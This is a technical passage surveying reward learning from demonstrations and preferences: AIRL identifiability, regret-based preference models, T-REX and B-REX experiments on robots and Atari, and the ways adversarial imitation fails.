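AIRL leaves a similar constant undetermined, and in both cases the constant matters only if behaviour affects when the episode ends. It can then reverse the task. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever, yet both rewards predict exactly the same judgements. In their episodic grid worlds, learning with this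 preference model went "catastrophically" wrong without a correction, and they suspect that this is partly why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding comparisons chosen to expose the constant produced near-optimal behaviour more often on all its datasets.

Shaping is easier to detect, because without discounting it adds Φ(end) − Φ(start) to a segment's return. A comparison can therefore reveal something about Φ unless the two segments have the same start and the same end. In the corridor from the background section, stepping from A to B and bumping into the wall at A both have a true reward of 0, so a judge who counts only reward would pick each half the time. A shaped reward with Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 2 predicts that the judge will pick the step to B 88% of the time, so enough repeated judgements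 would rule it out.

The proofs by Skalse and colleagues allow a direct comparison with demonstrations. The table gives what remains undetermined with unlimited data:

| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a maximum-entropy expert | Shaping, the split of reward among possible next states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
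| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Always the scale, and in some environments every change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero |

The segment result determines even the constant, because it includes comparisons with empty segments, whose return is zero.

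How a reward is divided among possible next states affects whether it transfers to new dynamics. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Adding 5 to the reward for landing in X and subtracting 5 from the reward for landing in Y leaves the average unchanged, so an expert would behave the same way under both rewards. If the dynamics then change so that the action always leads to X, the altered reward is too high by 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom can make a learned reward essentially arbitrary wherever the dynamics have changed. The preferences of a judge who sees where the agent landed can distinguish the two rewards. The problem also disappears if the reward cannot depend on the next state, so AIRL's state-only version avoids it by assumption.

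Knox and colleagues give an example of why noiseless judgements are not enough when outcomes are random. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins r or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average when r = 11 and −0.5 when r = 9. A judge who never errs gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to the safe action and the safe action to a loss.

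With finite data, coverage also matters. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry utilities are identifiable, up to an additive constant, only if the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A perfectly consistent ranking never meets this condition because the top item never loses, so the likelihood keeps rising as its utility grows. The fitted scale then depends partly on when training stops. A reward network reduces the coverage problem by sharing features between items, so a comparison of two segments also informs predictions about similar ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* treats comparisons as linear constraints that can be added to those from demonstrations. Each added constraint may rule out some of the rewards that still fit.

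### Judging decisions rather than rewards

A person watching the corridor would probably not choose at random between stepping towards the goal and bumping into the wall. The Bradley-Terry loss usually assumes that people judge a segment only by its partial return, the reward collected within it. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a segment starts and ends, and propose that they judge segments by regret, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of optimal.

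With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the regret of a segment is

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

where V* is the best return achievable from a state. In the grid world with −1 per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps directly away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and must now retrace them. Replacing the returns in the logistic formula with negative regrets gives a 98% preference for walking towards the goal.

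When the dynamics are random, a segment's regret is the sum of −A*(s, a) over its steps, where A* is the optimal advantage. An optimal action therefore has zero regret even if it turns out badly, and a judge who follows this model would not prefer buying a lottery ticket just because it won.

Regret judgements identify the right behaviour if judges compare every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often and the learned reward reproduces all their preference probabilities. The learned and true rewards must then rank all segments in the same order of regret. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal, so the segments with the least regret contain all the optimal actions and no others. Both rewards therefore have the same optimal policies. The argument also works for judges who never err, for episodes of varying length and for segments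 of a single step, all cases in which partial-return judgements can fail.

However, this guarantee covers only the optimal policies in the environment where people made the judgements. Shaping does not change an action's advantage, so comparisons based on regret cannot reveal shaping, whatever segments the judges see. These comparisons recover much the same quantity as the f that AIRL learns before separating out the reward, and it depends on the dynamics in the same way. The regret model therefore lacks some of the identification that makes partial-return comparisons attractive in theory.

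Some evidence suggests that the regret model describes people's preferences better than partial return does. Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The average test loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. When data were scarce, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often, but with larger datasets both models produced rewards that did so.

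The difference in loss is modest, and it comes from one small game whose reward the subjects had just been taught. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour, which is difficult in an unfamiliar task. Computing regret requires V* for every candidate reward, which in high-dimensional control brings back the repeated policy optimisation that comparisons were supposed to avoid. Knox and colleagues approximated V* using a set of policies prepared in advance and a linear reward.

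In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why the usual method, which assumes that people judge partial return, still works if they judge regret. The learner then fits the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others are negative, so a policy that maximises the sum of advantages is also optimal for the true reward. Treating the advantage as a reward also makes learning easier, since the agent can act well by looking one step ahead.

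Errors in the fit can make the learned rewards around a loop of states add up to more than zero, so an agent can collect reward forever by going round it.

Both the partial-return and regret models assume that a judge can always choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue that someone comparing a fast drive with a safe one may have good reason not to rank them, and that the usual practice of discarding such answers loses information about conflicting aims. Their model adds "incomparable" as an answer and learns several rewards at once. This loses some of the simplicity of classification, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference in returns, and they prove that no model with the behaviour they require can keep this convexity with two or more objectives.

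### The T-REX experiments

T-REX tested the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. To produce demonstrations, the researchers trained a policy on the ground-truth reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded trajectories from copies of the policy saved during training. They ranked the trajectories by ground-truth return and gave T-REX the ranking but not the returns.

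The robots were Half-Cheetah, Ant and the one-legged Hopper. Stage 1 used only the 9 or 12 worst trajectories for each robot, and later stages added better ones. Nine trajectories give only 36 comparisons, so the researchers cut the trajectories into 50-step segments and drew 5,000 random pairs for each task. Each segment inherited the rank of its trajectory. Some labels must be wrong, since a good trajectory can contain a bad segment, but the larger dataset made it possible to train a neural network.

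To limit overfitting, they trained an ensemble of five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation and used the average as the reward. They then trained a new policy on this fixed reward, plus the benchmark's penalty for large torques. Ordinary use of T-REX therefore includes the retraining test, at least in the original environment. Its reward also depends only on the state, which Fu and colleagues showed is necessary for transfer to arbitrary dynamics, but these experiments did not test transfer.

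The scores are the distances travelled. The last column is for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward:

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
| Half-Cheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| Half-Cheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
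| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

The Half-Cheetah results are the best evidence here that a ranking can reveal an aim the demonstrator never achieved. T-REX learned a reward from recordings that covered at most 12.52 units, and the policy trained on that reward covered 46.90. Hopper is less convincing because GAIL, which only imitates, also beat the best demonstration at every stage. On Ant, the T-REX policy barely moved, and it beat the Stage 1 demonstrations only because they had barely moved either. At Stage 2 it covered about an eighth of the best demonstration's distance, while behavioural cloning from observation, an imitation method that infers the missing actions, reached 26.56. The learned returns also tracked the true ones less closely on Ant than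 on the other robots.

For Atari, the researchers used 12 ranked trajectories per game and hid the score and the number of lives so that the network could not read them off the screen. In most games they trained on 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long, and the segment from the better trajectory never started earlier in the game than the segment from the worse one. This avoided comparing the end of a poor game with the start of a good one, where progress through the game could outweigh quality of play. In Enduro, a racing game, short segments did not work at all, so they used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories with most frames removed. According to *SPLASH!*, a likely reason T-REX has difficulty with long tasks is that different parts of such tasks are not comparable.

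The researchers trained three policies per game and reported the best, averaged over 30 games. They later replaced the ground-truth ranking with judgements from online crowd workers, which are in the last two columns:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Correct crowd labels | T-REX with crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 0.28 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
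| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.28 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 0 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

With ground-truth rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. On Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored nothing. When trained on recordings of novice human players, it beat the best of them at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not at Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, which also require navigating mazes.

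A high score does not always mean that the reward was accurate. The most spectacular result, on Q*bert, came from a reward that predicted true returns poorly. The policy had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations contained. Space Invaders gives better evidence of extrapolation. The observation with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had ever cleared the screen. (Why some learned rewards fail when a policy optimises them is a separate question, taken up later.)

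### How much the T-REX results prove

The main results relied on a perfect ranking, since the ground-truth returns decided which trajectory was better. The demonstrations also came from a steadily improving learner and so covered a convenient range of quality. (T-REX did about as well on most robot tasks when it ranked the recordings simply by when the learner had produced them.)

To test the effect of ranking mistakes, the researchers swapped neighbouring trajectories in the Stage 1 Hopper ranking. Performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. These swaps mostly confuse trajectories of similar quality, so real errors could be more or less damaging.

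The crowd experiment is more realistic. Six workers judged each pair of videos, and the researchers used the majority answer, dropping ties and pairs where most were unsure. The paper's text gives the labels' accuracy as 63% to 88%, although its appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed completely on Enduro but did slightly better than before on Beam Rider, where 37% of the labels were wrong. So the 15% figure from Hopper is not a general limit, and it probably matters which pairs people get wrong as well as how many.

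The gap between GAIL's scores and those of the ranking-based method reflects more than the value of rankings. GAIL cannot use rankings, and even a perfect imitator would only match its demonstrations. For the robots, it had to imitate the whole unlabelled mixture of better and worse recordings. The Atari comparison was fairer, because the researchers gave GAIL 10 trajectories from the policy behind the best demonstration. It still did worse than that demonstration in every game, so part of the gap there came from GAIL failing at imitation itself. This agrees with the difficulties Tucker and colleagues had with adversarial methods on Atari.

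The T-REX experiments did not include AIRL. On the robot tasks, T-REX also had access to the true torque penalty, which the state-only version of AIRL cannot represent. The penalty alone did not make the robots walk, so the learned reward must have contributed, but the penalty may have prevented the aggressive movement that Qureshi and colleagues blamed for flipping their ant. T-REX showed that ranked, poor demonstrations can be enough to learn a useful reward in high dimensions, but did not establish that rankings are better than good demonstrations.

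### Estimating uncertainty about the reward

Twelve ranked trajectories provide only 66 pairwise comparisons, and many rewards fit them. T-REX returns a single estimate, which does not show how much the alternatives differ. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) introduced Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REX), which samples many rewards in proportion to how well they explain the comparisons and how plausible they were beforehand.

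Earlier Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations are slow because checking whether an expert's action was good under a candidate reward requires finding the optimal policy for that reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman et al., 2020) estimates that a single sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor. Checking a reward against comparisons only requires adding up its values along the recorded trajectories.

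B-REX further reduces the computation needed for this addition. It first trains a network to summarise each state as a short list of features φ(s), 64 numbers in the Atari experiments. Training combines the T-REX ranking loss with tasks such as predicting the next state, the action that connected two states and the time between them. B-REX then freezes the network and represents the reward as a weighted sum, w·φ(s). The return of a trajectory is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the trajectory's features and has to be calculated only once.

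The sampler starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts every change that increases the posterior probability, and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. Over many steps, it visits each set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. From 66 comparisons, Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

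Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. They also beat T-REX in three games, including Breakout (390.7 against 221.3), but lost narrowly on Seaquest and more clearly on Enduro. Averaging can improve scores substantially over using the single most probable reward, as it did on Enduro (487.7 against 135.0).

The samples also show when a predicted return is unreliable. On Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. Its true score was zero, but its average predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of a competent policy, because many of the sampled reward functions gave a small reward for each step. The 5th percentile of its predicted returns was −1,557, against 31.5 for the competent policy, so a cautious user would have rejected it.

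Choosing policies cautiously can also mean rejecting a good one. On Breakout, a policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 in the actual game, but its 5th percentile was −370.2, probably because it hit rows of bricks that no demonstration had reached. Adding one ranked trajectory from each policy corrected both estimates, raising the good policy's 5th percentile to 289.1 and lowering the idle policy's to −13.5. B-REX is therefore useful for choosing which comparisons to ask for next. However, its uncertainty covers only the final weights, so it cannot account for anything the frozen features leave out.

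Brown and colleagues also compared B-REX with Bayesian IRL in grid worlds small enough for the older method to be computationally practical. B-REX always performed significantly better when both methods received ranked, suboptimal demonstrations. With more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, Bayesian IRL performed significantly better, even though B-REX used automatically generated comparisons that ranked random behaviour below the expert's. The researchers therefore recommend Bayesian IRL when a few near-optimal demonstrations are available and the environment is easy to solve.

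## How adversarial reward recovery fails

AIRL's guarantees apply to the end of training, when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. Some failures prevent training from reaching that point, while others remain even after perfect convergence because matching an expert's behaviour does not determine the expert's reward. Much of the evidence comes from GAIL or from imitation scores, so it bears more directly on the training loop that GAIL and AIRL share than on the rewards AIRL recovers.

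### A discriminator that wins too easily

A useful discriminator scores a slightly better attempt slightly higher. With few demonstrations, however, a large network can memorise the expert's states and classify everything else as the policy's, so good and bad attempts both score close to zero. GAIL's usual reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. If a poor action has D = 0.001 and a better one has D = 0.002, their rewards differ by only 0.001, and the policy gets almost no guidance. With AIRL's log-odds reward, they differ by 0.69. This larger difference helps only if the discriminator ranks bad attempts correctly, and training barely enforces this ranking once the discriminator can separate all of them from the expert.

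Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. The tasks used five simulated robots, including Humanoid, and a simulated hand that had to align a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. Agents did very well on the four easier robots without regularisation of the discriminator, but regularisation mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, worked best overall, but dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were only slightly worse. Without such constraints on the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was roughly 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

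Human demonstrations needed more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates than demonstrations from trained policies. GAIL's reward did better than AIRL's log-odds with human demonstrations, but worse with demonstrations from trained policies. A policy often can't match people exactly. In the hand tasks, for example, people stopped when they thought they had finished, but the agent always had to continue for 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's reward does better with human demonstrations because its objective limits the penalty for visiting a state the expert never visits, whereas AIRL's does not. The comparison covers only two tasks, so it is weak evidence about human data in general.

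*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses another repair, updating the policy several times for each discriminator update. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) tunes a range of algorithms in one setup and recommends considering non-adversarial methods instead. None of these imitation results shows whether a better-behaved discriminator also yields a better reward, because the researchers scored the policies trained alongside the discriminator.

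### Value estimates that lag behind the reward

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state and action, and use its predictions to improve the policy. These predictions can gradually become accurate when the reward is fixed. In adversarial training, however, each discriminator update changes the reward, so the critic's existing predictions are for the old reward.

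The critic can take many passes over the data to reflect a change in the reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an update lowers the reward by 0.1 on every step of a gait that the robot could continue indefinitely. The correct value of the gait falls by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The estimate of a critic trained on one-step targets falls by only 0.1 on the first pass, and even with perfect updates it takes 69 passes to fall by half the correct amount. Until the critic catches up, the policy may keep using a gait that the discriminator already rejects.

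There is little direct evidence for this failure. The closest comes from Orsini and colleagues, who initialised some policies with behavioural cloning. These policies usually deteriorated quickly because an untrained critic and discriminator were guiding the updates, and in most environments the initialisation helped very little overall. The experiment shows that bad estimates can quickly ruin a good policy, but it does not separate the critic's errors from the discriminator's.

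In algorithms that reuse old data, the stored rewards also become outdated. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) recalculated the reward with the latest discriminator each time they drew a stored step. Their method needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL, which can need up to 25 million. Recalculation corrects the stored rewards but not the critic's predictions. Training the discriminator more slowly, or making more policy updates between its changes, gives the critic time to adjust.

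Reusing data also conflicts with AIRL's discriminator, which contains the current policy's action probability π(a|s), because the stored steps come from many earlier policies. Weighting the old steps could in principle correct for this. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates noisy. They found that their method still worked well, mostly with a GAIL discriminator. The mismatch may matter more for AIRL. Orsini and colleagues found that including log π in the discriminator significantly hurt performance, mainly because it did not work with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old data and rewards the policy for randomness.

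Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, got close to expert performance with AIRL and SAC on four simulated robots. They had a buffer of a million expert steps and updated the policy several times per discriminator update, while Orsini and colleagues kept every 20th step of 11 demonstrations, or at most about 550 steps per robot. SAC can therefore work for imitation with AIRL, but the good results may depend on far more expert data than most users have.

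### Rewards that depend on when the episode ends

An episode can end early, for example when Hopper falls over or an arm reaches its target. Standard implementations treat all reward after that point as zero, so the sign of the learned reward can bias the policy towards longer or shorter episodes. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is always positive and favours longer episodes, while the alternative log D is always negative and favours shorter ones.

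Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the policy instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for stepping from 1 to 2, because this step makes up half of both the expert's steps and the policy's. It gives D = 2/3 for reaching the goal and D = 0 for going back. The GAIL rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the route with the loop has a return of 2.44. The backward step gets no reward because the expert never takes it, but the loop still has the higher return because it lets the agent collect the 0.69 twice.

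AIRL's log-odds reward has no fixed sign, but it can still bias the policy toward ending episodes early. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's steps, so most rewards are negative. If every step has a reward of −2 and the discount factor is 0.99, continuing indefinitely gives a return of −2/(1 − 0.99) = −200, while ending the episode immediately gives 0. A walking robot can therefore improve its return by falling over if that ends the episode. An overconfident discriminator is more harmful in tasks with this kind of early termination.

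The bias can also produce good scores for the wrong reason. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper with the discriminator fixed at 0.5 for every state and action, so every step earned the same positive reward. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, the policy reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning. It could do this because staying upright is a large part of Hopper's task. When a simulated arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

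Their fix adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. An extra discriminator input indicates that the episode is over, and the discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. If the expert never falls, only the policy's data contain the absorbing state after a fall, so the state gets a low reward. If the expert finishes quickly, the state appears often in the expert's data, which makes finishing attractive. In the example with −2 per step, an absorbing state that also earns −2 makes falling worth about −200, so the robot gains nothing by falling.

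The repair works well for imitation. With it, the arm learned to reach the block from noisy human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues found it crucial in tasks with episodes of varying length. Without it, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others in tasks where longer episodes went with better behaviour, and the advantage disappeared once they added the absorbing state. (Calculating the absorbing state's total value directly, as in the −200 example, was much less stable in practice than letting the critic learn it.)

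An absorbing state can also make the undetermined constant in AIRL's reward harmless. Every episode then in effect lasts forever, so adding the same constant to all rewards changes every return equally. This works only if the user keeps the absorbing state's reward when freezing g. Discarding it and treating the reward after an episode ends as zero brings the bias back.

### Discriminators that use irrelevant cues

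A discriminator may distinguish the expert from the policy by features unrelated to the task. The risk grows as the policy improves. At first, the discriminator can tell them apart by the policy's clumsy movements. Once the policy moves like the expert, only incidental differences remain, such as the lighting or the starting positions of objects, and training pushes the discriminator to use them. The policy often can't change these features, so a reward based on them can't guide its learning.

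*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) tested GAIL on a simulated robot arm that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. GAIL learned to lift a red block but failed when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks, because the discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. An improved version of GAIL did much better when training episodes started from positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use starting positions to tell the policy from the demonstrations. The improved version's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 new, successful human demonstrations below 0.5, which means it classified them as the policy's.

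General regularisation does not solve this, because the discriminator has to detect the red block's position, and a network that can do that can usually detect the other blocks' positions too. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. Randomly changing the images' brightness, cropping and rotation helped more, raising the improved version's reward from about 5 to about 30 out of 200.

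Żołna and colleagues' own repair trains the discriminator to ignore cues unrelated to the task. They collected the first 10 frames of expert and policy episodes, when neither the expert nor the policy had done anything useful. If the discriminator classified at least half of these frames correctly, they reversed its training objective on them so that it unlearned the cues it was using. Combined with the image changes, this raised the reward to about 180. Without the image changes, the reward reached only about 10, so the task needed both. Their method also reached expert-level performance on four other manipulation tasks, including stacking and insertion. A comparison agent trained on the true reward, given only on success, solved just one of the four, which shows how useful a discriminator's denser reward can be when it depends on task-relevant features.

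To use this method, someone must still find data that contain the irrelevant differences but nothing about the task. Early frames worked here, although performance declined with more than about 20 of them, and they would not reveal a difference that appears only later in the episode. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same mechanism and proposes regularising the discriminator towards features that have a stable, causal relation to expert behaviour. These experiments used GAIL, but AIRL trains its discriminator on the same classification task. AIRL's state-only g could therefore pick up the same cues, and freezing the reward would preserve them.

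### Rewards tied to the training dynamics

As the corridor with swapped buttons showed, a reward attached to actions can produce the wrong behavior when the dynamics change, even if training converged perfectly. A simpler example shows how much reward this can lose. Button 1 takes the agent to X for a reward of 2, and button 2 takes it to Y for a reward of 0. The episode then ends. A maximum-entropy expert presses button 1 with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. AIRL without a separate state-only reward learns f = log π, which is −0.13 for button 1 and −2.13 for button 2.

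Now someone swaps the buttons. The learned reward is still 2 points higher for button 1, so a new maximum-entropy policy presses it 88% of the time and mostly ends up in Y. Its true average reward falls from 1.76 to 0.24, well below the 1.00 it would get by pressing at random.

AIRL's split into g and h is meant to recover a reward for being in X instead, but later studies often found that the result transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of SAC during reward learning. They consider an expert who maximises ordinary return and a learner that also receives SAC's randomness bonus with weight α. If the learned state reward r′ reproduces the expert's policy π*, they show that

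r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π*(a′|s′)]

for some potential Φ. The last term depends on what the expert would do next, and therefore on the training dynamics. An algorithm without the bonus, such as PPO, does not produce this term.

The extra term in the formula arises because the expert and the learner have different objectives, so the formula does not show that SAC always ties the reward to the dynamics. In the original transfer theorem, Fu and colleagues give both an entropy bonus, and the term cancels. AIRL's log-odds reward already contains −log π, so adding SAC's bonus counts randomness twice. The problem is therefore better attributed to a mismatch in the amount of randomness than to SAC itself.

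Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the practical advice. They learned rewards with PPO or SAC, then trained new policies on them with either algorithm. They tested three changes of maze, an ant with disabled legs and an ant with legs twice as long, with five runs each. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Policies trained with SAC on rewards learned with PPO did best overall, and came close to policies trained on the true reward. This is the best evidence here that AIRL's rewards can transfer when each stage uses a suitable algorithm, although all the tasks involve only reaching a place or running forwards.

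Another fix is to collect demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics. In the button example, let x be the reward advantage of X over Y, and b the advantage of pressing button 1 regardless of where it leads. The original demonstrations show only that x + b = 2. After the swap, the expert favours button 2 to the same degree, so x − b = 2. The two equations give x = 2 and b = 0.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the dynamics under which to collect demonstrations when demonstrations are hard to collect. For example, a laboratory might easily change an object's mass or friction but need a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their algorithm first cycles through the available settings to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the setting where the optimal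 policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain after earlier demonstrations. After n rounds, the worst loss across the available settings shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of settings. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

This guarantee is stronger than AIRL's in one respect, because the reward may depend on actions. But it assumes a finite set of states and actions, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For dynamics outside the available set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the expert gives. Villin and colleagues did not use an adversarial method, so their result shows what varied demonstrations can determine, but not whether AIRL would find it on Humanoid.

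### Random transitions

When an action can have several outcomes, AIRL's f no longer fits its target, log π(a|s), because f includes γh(s′), which varies with the next state. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, and γh is 2 higher in X than in Y. Even if f is correct on average, it will be 1 too high when the agent reaches X and 1 too low when it reaches Y. The discriminator then outputs 0.73 for the step to X and 0.27 for the step to Y, although the policy and the expert behave identically. Further training can reduce these errors by bringing h(X) and h(Y) closer together, but then h no longer equals the value function, and g may have to change to compensate.

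Kang describes a 2024 fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average over possible next states, estimated with a learned dynamics model. The formula then fits again, apart from errors introduced by the model. But AIRL loses the advantage of not needing a dynamics model, and an accurate one can be hard to learn for a high-dimensional system.

Even a perfect model would not guarantee the right reward. Suppose that from S the agent can wait in S, move to M, or gamble and land in X or Y with equal probability. From M, X and Y it always returns to S. Adding 1 to the reward in X and subtracting 1 from the reward in Y leaves the gamble's average value unchanged, so demonstrations would look the same under either reward. This ambiguity remains even if the reward depends only on the state, because the agent collects the altered amounts one step after the gamble.

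This example satisfies the linking condition that Fu and colleagues require, since the agent can reach all four states from S in one step. They conclude in their transfer proof that every state reachable from S must have the same potential. That follows when transitions are deterministic, but with random transitions only the average potential after each action has to be the same. Kang gives the condition that is needed, called completeness, which requires that only constant potentials have the same average after every action, in every state. In the example, a potential of +1 in X, −1 in Y and 0 elsewhere violates it.

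Completeness is often easy to satisfy if the actions have varied effects. In Fu and colleagues' small random problems, requiring equal averages across the 4 actions gives 3 equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials. When transition probabilities are drawn at random, the only solutions are almost always constant potentials, which helps explain why AIRL recovered the reward there. Completeness is more likely to fail in a system with few actions, or with several actions that have similar average effects. A user who does not know the dynamics cannot check whether it holds.

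Zhang and colleagues also noticed that linking is not always enough, and proposed another condition. Let P be the matrix of state transition probabilities under the optimal policy, and I the identity matrix. They require P − I to have rank one less than the number of states, and argue that AIRL then recovers the reward as γ approaches 1. The argument has a gap because it averages the equations over the policy's actions, leaving one per state. This removes the comparison between actions that rules out potentials, so any potential satisfies the averaged equations for some error in the reward. The gambling example meets their rank condition if the policy sometimes takes each action, but its reward is still ambiguous.

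Where transitions are random, a user can still fix the reward of one action in advance or collect demonstrations under different dynamics.

### Rewards that work only near the final policy

AIRL's final reward can be hard to optimise from scratch, because the discriminator may have lost information about early, bad policies. A reward for walking may distinguish a good stride from a slightly worse one but give arbitrary values to a robot lying on its back. A new policy begins in states like these, and it may stay in one that happens to have a high reward.

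Theory gives little assurance about the recovered reward in unvisited states, because the data do not constrain g there. A neural network will still output a value, but that value depends on how the network extrapolates. Extrapolation can fail even for successful behaviour, as shown by the 25 new demonstrations that the robot-arm discriminator rejected. Kang adds that if training stops before convergence, f reflects the current state of adversarial training rather than the expert's advantage.

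The obvious fix is to keep old policy samples as negative examples, as Fu and colleagues did. A large buffer still contains the falls and flailing of early training, so the discriminator has to keep scoring them. Orsini and colleagues found that the largest possible buffers worked best, although they measured imitation, not retraining. In AIRL, old samples also create the mismatch described earlier, because the formula uses the current policy's probabilities.

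Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They saved the reward learned with PPO at six points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps for the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant. They then froze each copy and used SAC to train new policies on it in changed environments. Every copy gave consistently good results over five runs. A late AIRL reward can therefore be good enough to train a policy from scratch, and the success did not depend on which of the six copies was used.

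They chose those periods because they judged that the reward had been learned by then, and noted that the ant's reward was still changing after 4 million steps. A user without the true reward would find it harder to know when to stop. The tasks may also have been easy. A reward for forward speed or closeness to a goal can extrapolate sensibly to states that were rare in the discriminator's training data, but a reward for a task that requires several skills in sequence may not extrapolate as well.

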